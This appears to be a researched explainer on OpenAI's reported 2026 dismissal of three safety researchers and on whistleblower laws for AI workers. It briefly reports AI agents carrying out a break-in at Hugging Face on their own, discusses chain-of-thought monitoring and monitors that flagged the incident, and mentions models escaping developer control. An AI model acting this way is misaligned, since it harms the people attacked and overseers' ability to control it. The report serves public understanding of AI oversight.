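| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their explanation | What outsiders cannot check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the rules were still developing | His messages, and the rules in force at the time |
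| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, and later opened one sensitive email by accident | The mailbox logs and her requests to remove the access |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The materials, and what executives had approved |

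### Korbak and the rules for talking to METR

Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal orally, so he has no document from the company that he could publish. He says the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for it "in real time". That is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the policies were clear. OpenAI could largely settle this disagreement by publishing the rules that applied in August, with any confidential parts removed. But the letter says only that Korbak "made every effort" to act within the policies, which is a weaker claim than saying he always did.

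OpenAI had appointed him to talk to METR, so the question is whether he told METR more than the company had authorised. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. Dismissing him a month later could not keep the report's contents secret, but it could make his successor more cautious.

### Wang and the executive's email

Wang had worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to. Her inbox mixed the two accounts without showing which one a message belonged to. She clicked on a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

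Her story would be the easiest of the three to verify, because the events should have left records: two requests to IT, a log of the opened email, and her message to the executive. If those records match what she says, dismissal was a very harsh response. OpenAI's decision would be easier to justify if the log showed that she had opened many such emails.

Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Her own case only weakly supports this, since the reason she says OpenAI gave her was unrelated to either.

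### Balesni and what counts as sensitive

Balesni was trying to arrange an agreement between AI companies on monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Safety researchers check it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. A model becomes less monitorable when its written reasoning is harder to understand or leaves out what matters. No company wants to give up a more capable design to keep reasoning readable if its competitors won't do the same, so Balesni had to talk to people outside OpenAI.

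He says he did this in discussion with board members and top executives and checked in with his managers throughout. According to Koch and his co-authors, OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

The letter confirms that Balesni shared materials, so he and OpenAI probably disagree about whether they were still sensitive after he had edited them. Suppose a company finds that a new training method makes 40 per cent of a model's reasoning unreadable. A researcher there wants other companies to agree to a limit, so she deletes the method and the figure and writes only that some new designs make reasoning harder to read. A competitor couldn't copy the method from what she wrote, but could guess that her company is trying such designs. She and her employer could then honestly disagree about whether she had shared anything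 confidential.

### The suspected leak and the Signal chats

On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and concerns about that technique. The three deny being the source and argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own work on limits across companies. Their argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot test the denial.

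Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Bloomberg had mentioned infrastructure rather than model designs, so even the subject of the alleged leak is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

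OpenAI had worked with Redwood that summer, so contact with Greenblatt was not suspicious in itself. An investigator might see the disappearing messages as an attempt to hide something, but many people use the setting for ordinary privacy. OpenAI cannot quote a deleted message to prove a leak, and the researchers cannot produce it to clear themselves.

### Retaliation or a breach of trust

Some people drew conclusions on the first day. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote on 1 October that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who complained that Altman talked about slowing down for safety while allegedly firing the people hired to provide it. None of the three researchers had yet given an account, so these reactions are weak evidence of why OpenAI acted.

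Koch and his co-authors wrote after the letter appeared and had more information. They argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They support AI whistleblowers professionally, which gives them a reason to see the case this way. But two of the three researchers say that OpenAI itself cited their contact with outside safety groups. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of an incident that embarrassed the company.

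The retaliation reading is weak mainly because none of the researchers has identified a particular warning that OpenAI was trying to stop or punish. Their letter does not use the words "whistleblower" or "retaliation". Balesni went further on X, writing, according to ABC News, that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, likewise summarises their position as a claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

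Nolan quotes a more sceptical view from Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI. Bullock noted that California's protection covers reports to the government or inside a company, but not reports to private groups or the press. He added that disclosures to private safety organisations "probably shouldn't be" protected. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, and said he would wait for more facts.

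There are good arguments for Bullock's position. A private group may have no legal duty to keep a secret, and an employee could choose one that shared her opinions. These arguments are weaker when the company has invited the evaluator in. If the company can dismiss its own staff for being too open with the evaluator, the evaluator learns only what managers want it to know. An evaluation contract could list what staff may share and forbid the company to punish them for sharing it. That would give employees a clear rule without giving every private organisation the status of a regulator.

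OpenAI also had reasons to worry about security. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Nobody has suggested that the three researchers were involved, but managers who suspect spying are likely to be less tolerant of private chats with outsiders. An employer may have sound legal reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation, but OpenAI publicly accused the three researchers of misconduct and then withheld the details they would need to answer the accusation. The researchers mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say that nobody at the company ever raised it with them.

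The public evidence is at least as consistent with a dispute over who decides what outside evaluators may see as it is with retaliation. The two can overlap, because a company annoyed by its safety staff may enforce a vague rule more strictly against them.

### What followed the dismissals

The researchers ended their letter by asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict METR's work.

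Comparing how many staff sign petitions before and after the dismissals would be a rough test of their claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If a similar petition now attracted only a few dozen names, that would support the claim, although staff might refuse to sign for other reasons.

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November, Constantin reports. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. OpenAI was not obliged to answer the letter, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign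 of a reply, or of a lawsuit over the dismissals.

Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also said that two employees had warned OpenAI executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention this exchange in its 31 August reply to a previous letter from Casar.

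If the report is accurate, this was a much clearer warning than anything the three dismissed researchers are known to have said. The employees identified a specific weakness and took it to people who could fix it, and the executives gave a commercial reason for not slowing down. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours in advance. The test was easy because the company already knew what had happened, but the result supports the two employees' view that monitoring mattered.

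Two official inquiries into OpenAI began at about the same time as the dismissals. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry is known to cover the dismissals, though investigators could ask about them.

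### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had earlier fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later gave his side in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz summarises.

Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones. He sent it to the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. He says that when OpenAI later dismissed him, someone told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

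The main official reason involved a different document. Six months earlier, he had shared brainstorming notes with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he maintains was already public. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not remember whom he had sent the document to. It also disliked some of his conversations with outsiders about policy.

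Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner says he removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it, and OpenAI dismissed both men over how they had handled information. But Aschenbrenner has a stronger case that OpenAI retaliated against him, because he had bypassed his managers to warn the board about a specific danger and says OpenAI explicitly linked this to his dismissal. The board was responsible for overseeing the company, so sending it a memo about security could hardly count as a leak.

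Aschenbrenner's account rests on his word alone. Mowshowitz found no response from OpenAI more than a week after the interview. OpenAI may also have been punishing him for disloyalty, either as well as the memo or instead of it. The Decoder describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, and Aschenbrenner says he refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign.

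### Jacob Coxon and the warnings from Anthropic

The CBS News report on the three dismissals includes a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who repeated a warning about AI in testimony. This is almost certainly Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to appear while the city considered a package of AI safety bills.

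Coxon had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. In his resignation posts on X, he said that AI companies were not acting responsibly. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". He warned that some developers thought this could happen by the end of the decade (ABC13 Houston, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He told CBS that AI development did not look very different from science fiction films such as *Terminator* (CBS News, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026).

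A senior colleague at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, speaking personally and not for the company. In the same month, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. Nolan reports this but does not connect it with Coxon.

Coxon's account is good evidence of what his colleagues believed, and the senior colleague's agreement strengthens it. His experience is much weaker evidence that they were right. A pre-training researcher can see how fast models are improving, but no measurement inside a company could show that AI will threaten human life by 2030. The warning about OpenAI's monitoring was very different, because it concerned a fault that managers could have checked within days.

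It nevertheless reached far more people. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts, but The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported 100 million views, which could include repeat views by the same person. Three senators who had disagreed about AI then backed the same bill. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

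Within days, a second insider spoke publicly. The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) identifies him as Joe Benton, who describes himself as the former manager of Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team. Scalable oversight is research into how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Benton called for greater transparency and for safeguards independent of the companies. The three OpenAI researchers made similar requests a month later.

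## Laws and bills that protect people who report AI risks

When AI employees asked for a "right to warn" in 2024, almost no laws covered their situation. California has since passed one, the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to AI, and Congress is considering a bill. These measures mostly protect people who report to a manager or a government agency. They do much less for people who talk to outside safety groups. OpenAI reportedly held such contact against two of the researchers it dismissed in 2026.

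How much such a law helps an employee depends on whether it covers her, what she may report and to whom, what retaliation it bans, and what she can claim if her employer retaliates anyway.

### The gap before 2026

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer may dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower laws are exceptions, and Congress has usually passed them for one industry at a time, after something went wrong. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the protections for financial whistleblowers to the collapse of the energy company Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. One federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even when nobody has broken a rule, but it covers only government employees.

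California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company turns off monitoring of its AI agents during tests. If the company has told investors that the monitoring is always on, she can report possible securities fraud. If it has told investors nothing, she may have no violation to report, even though the agents are just as dangerous.

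### Section 211, the American law for nuclear workers

In 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, Congress passed a law to protect nuclear industry workers who report safety risks. It strengthened the law, now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, in 1992. The law covers people who work for nuclear power companies, their contractors and subcontractors, and the government's own nuclear agencies. They may report a suspected breach of nuclear safety law to their employer or the government, refuse to do work that would break it, and testify to Congress. Their employer may not fire them or give them worse pay or conditions for doing so.

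Section 211 is also formally limited to breaches of the law, but in practice it covers most serious dangers because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed rules on reactor design. One rule requires the physics of a reactor core to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity while the reactor is producing power. An American engineer who found the RBMK's void coefficient in a new design could have cited that rule, but an AI researcher has far fewer rules to cite.

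A worker who suffers retaliation goes through these steps:

1. She complains to the Department of Labor within 180 days.
2. The department notifies the employer. It investigates if she can make an initial case that her report contributed to the punishment.
3. Either side can challenge the result and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.
4. If the department has not issued a final decision within a year, she can take the case to a federal court.

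The burden of proof favours the worker. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the employer's decision, meaning that it played some part. The employer then loses unless it has "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

Suppose an engineer reports a faulty valve and loses her job a month later, officially for lateness. The judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that the report played some part, and also 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her for lateness anyway. If she had to prove that she would have kept her job by staying silent, she would lose, because that is only 40 per cent likely. Under section 211 she wins, because she only has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, while the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.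 That standard has no official number, but lawyers often put it at around 75 per cent, which is more than the company can show.

If the worker wins, the department orders the employer to give her the job back, with back pay and legal costs, and it can add damages. The NRC also forbids agreements that stop workers from reporting to it. It may not delay action on a serious hazard because a retaliation case is still running, and it can shut the reactor down before the case ends.

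### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, on the same day.

The Senate text covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer does not have to be an AI company, so a nurse could use the law to report a dangerous diagnostic system at her hospital. The definition of AI leaves out ordinary products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

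People could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign organisation, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of that definition would close the gap because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law.

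But the bill defines the violation as the company's failure to respond to a danger, so an employee who reports a danger on the day she finds it may have no violation to report yet. A court would probably protect her anyway, since the bill covers anyone who reasonably believes there was a violation. The bill would still be clearer if it protected reports of the danger itself.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and any member of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer with authority to deal with the problem. People do not have to report to the company before going outside it. The employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for making a protected report, and this ban still applies after the job ends.

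Employees file complaints with the Department of Labor, as nuclear workers do, but under the procedure for airline employees. That procedure has the same burden of proof as section 211 but a shorter deadline of 90 days. If the department takes more than 180 days to decide, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

An employee who wins gets the job back, with her seniority, and twice her lost pay with interest, plus damages and legal costs. Suppose she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months:

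2 × 1.5 × $300,000 = $900,000

This is a large sum, but it is about half the lowest estimate of the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes equity, which could be worth more than an AI researcher's salary.

Under the bill, no contract could take these rights away, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration before she sought help. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could therefore no longer stop a former employee from going to a regulator. The agreement could still forbid her to criticise the company in public, because the bill does not protect public criticism. The bill would not have covered Kokotajlo's announcement on a public forum that he had lost confidence in OpenAI.

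Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about foreign spies is a much better fit for the bill, because it described exactly the kind of security lapse the bill defines. The company could argue that an outside director does not "work for" it, but such a director plainly has authority to act. The bill would not have protected the notes he shared with outside researchers. On the public facts, it also would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR or Mikita Balesni's with other safety groups, because its list of recipients does not include private organisations.

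### Progress in Congress

The Senate version of the bill went to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, and the House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year. They write that the amendment strengthens the protections by extending them to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered contractors.

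*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. As of early December 2026, neither the amendment nor the original bill was known to have become law.

The best-known response in Congress to the October dismissals was a letter from 20 House Democrats to OpenAI. Constantin reports that they asked the company not to fire people who share safety information and to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. The request about firing would protect more people than Grassley's bill, which covers only reports to managers and officials, but OpenAI is free to refuse it.

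### California's SB 53

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now, since companies keep training bigger models.

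SB 53 protects two groups of employees differently. Any employee can report a company for breaking the law, including the new duties that SB 53 imposes. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. An employee who knows that her company has hidden an incident can now go to the authorities, which may be the law's most useful effect.

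Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, but a court could limit it to a small team. A programmer who notices something alarming outside her job may have no protection. Contractors have none because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

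The danger also has to be very large. It must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. And the model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
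- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of killing 5,000 people in one attack could qualify, if a court considers 1 per cent a material risk, but a model certain to cause 40 deaths a year in separate accidents would not. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person is also excluded, however much damage it does. Employees have to work this out before they know whether they are protected.

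Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body, and they think it's unclear whether the law would have protected her. The agents carried out a cyberattack on their own, which is one of the three ways a risk can qualify. But she would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at a website for developers doesn't obviously threaten either. Her safest course would have been to check whether OpenAI was breaking any promise in its published safety plan.

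Covered employees may report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The company may not use a contract or internal rule to prevent these reports, or retaliate against employees who make them.

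Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update the employee on the investigation every month and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. This fills a gap in OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for dealing with AI safety concerns. But anonymity may be hard to preserve when only a few people could have known about a problem, and the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify the author. An employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief.

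An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, with the same burden of proof as a nuclear worker. She can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to get her job back while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's action would frighten her colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. A lawsuit is a much bigger threat to the company than a fine, because the state can charge at most $10,000 for breaking the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53.

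The public cannot yet tell whether employees are using the law. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general will publish anonymised information about them every year from January 2027. No lawsuit under the new provisions was publicly known by early December 2026.

One dismissal shows how narrow the danger provision is. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason, the three kinds of danger in SB 53 do not include a risk that a chatbot will harm children. To be protected, she would have needed to show that she had reported a breach of some law.

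### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader than California's. Since 2022 it has covered current and former employees and individual contractors in every industry. They may report either a breach of the law or what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of casualties, and LawAI observes that a serious danger to even one person can be enough.

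A New York employee may report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a legislature, court or regulator. She must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body unless, for instance, the danger is imminent or she expects the employer to destroy evidence. If the employer retaliates, she can sue to get back her job and lost pay, and for punitive damages if the retaliation was deliberate or malicious.

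New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates AI developers but has no whistleblower section of its own. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These duties give employees more possible breaches to report under section 740, just as SB 53's duties do under California law.

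A safety tester in a company's New York office therefore has wider protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco, even though New York, unlike California, has no special law for AI whistleblowers. The difference matters because most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California.

### The European Union

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and each member country has its own law to carry it out. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended the directive to breaches of the act. Before then, someone reporting an AI problem had to connect it to another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection, to be covered by the directive.

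The directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over someone else's report, which could matter in an industry where couples sometimes work for the same company.

The directive covers reports of breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, if the person reporting has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It does not cover a danger that breaks no rule, and neither did California law before SB 53, but the AI Act has more rules that a developer could breach. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. Ignoring a grave danger could breach the first of these duties.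 Some of the act's other duties start later, so failing to meet them is not yet a breach.

An employee may report through the company's internal channel or go straight to a public authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. A company normally has three months to tell her what it has done about her report. She may also go public in the situations listed in OpenAI's European appendix, such as a missed deadline or an imminent danger.

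If an employee is dismissed after reporting, the court presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. This favours the employee even more than the American test, which first requires her to show a connection between the two. National law sets the amount of compensation. Contracts cannot remove these rights, and someone who meets the directive's conditions does not break trade secret law by reporting. The protection comes from the laws of the member countries, so it does little for a researcher employed in California.

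### One report to four recipients

Ana, the invented safety tester, found that an unreleased model often gave a novice workable instructions for sabotaging a town's water supply. Suppose she tells her manager, then a regulator, then an outside safety group, and finally a newspaper. How well each law protects her depends partly on how the sabotage works.

If the instructions explain how to poison the water, the model may be helping with a chemical weapon, and SB 53 covers her report as long as more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. If they explain how to hack the pumps, a person is directing the attack, and SB 53's danger provision does not apply even if the casualties would be the same. She could then rely only on a breach, such as the company breaking a promise in its safety plan not to release such a model.

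| Law | Manager | Regulator | Outside safety group | Newspaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 | If poison, or if the company breaks its plan | Same as for a manager | No | No |
| New York law | Yes | Yes, because she told her manager first | No | No |
| EU rules, if she works in Europe | If the release would breach the AI Act | Same as for a manager | No | Sometimes |

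In Europe, the company would have three months to answer her, but the model comes out in six weeks. She could not wait for the deadline to expire, so she would have to convince a court that the danger was imminent.

None of the laws protects her report to the safety group. Even the European rules do not cover it, because a confidential conversation with a private organisation is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. So in Europe she might have more protection if she told the public than if she told a few experts who could check her results discreetly. A legislature could correct this by letting a regulator approve safety groups to receive reports.

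### Objections and replies

Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This is their reply to the complaint employers may make that the phrase is too vague, since people inside the companies disagree about which AI risks are real. Their evidence comes from government employees, and courts may find it harder to apply the phrase to a danger nobody has seen yet. But the exact numbers in SB 53 may be no easier for an employee to apply, because an employee can often tell that a danger is serious without being able to tell whether it would injure 40 people or 60.

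The California legislature tried to limit costs for smaller companies by requiring only large developers to run the anonymous channel. Grassley's bill would cover nearly every employer that uses AI, but would not require any of them to set up a channel or file paperwork. Their main cost would be defending themselves against retaliation claims, some of which will be unfounded. Dismissed employees would have a reason to file such claims because they could receive double back pay.

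The legislators reduced the risk of leaks by limiting who may receive a report. In California, the attorney general must also consider trade secrets and national security before passing a report to other parts of government. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so reports that contain trade secrets could still be a problem. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. If Ana's evidence contained a trade secret and nobody had broken a law, the company could argue that her report was unlawful. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence to the bill.

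Grassley argues for the bill on the grounds that Congress cannot keep up with AI without insiders. Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases, quotes him as saying that "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up". That is a good argument for protecting reports to Congress, but information alone may not be enough. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has clear jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. By contrast, the NRC can order a change to a reactor. An official who believed Ana's report might still be unable to delay the release.

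The state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Supporters of a single national law argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. California used similar reasoning when it barred its own cities and counties from regulating the same risks.

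In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office responded to the worry about lost protections by saying that the draft would turn the leading state rules against retaliation into national standards. Whether that is a gain depends on which state's rules Congress copies. California's would apply the 50-casualty threshold nationwide, while New York's would protect far more reports. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of their draft as a bill, and the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* mentions audits and transparency reports but no whistleblower rules. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower chapter, the older state law would still protect Californian employees who report breaches of the law, but not those who report dangers that break no law.

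| | Section 211 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | SB 53 | New York section 740 | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Nuclear workers, including contractors' staff | Employees and contractors, current and former | Safety staff for dangers; all employees for breaches | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | Workers, contractors, applicants, suppliers' staff |
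| What they may report | Breaches of nuclear safety law | Security lapses, federal breaches, neglected dangers | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of law | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | Employer, government, Congress | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Managers, attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors, public bodies | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public |
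| What the employer may not do | Dismiss or discriminate | Dismiss, threaten, blacklist, harass | Retaliate or block reports by contract | Dismiss, threaten, penalise | Retaliate in any form |
| Remedy | Job, back pay, damages | Job, double back pay, damages | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Job, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Compensation under national law |
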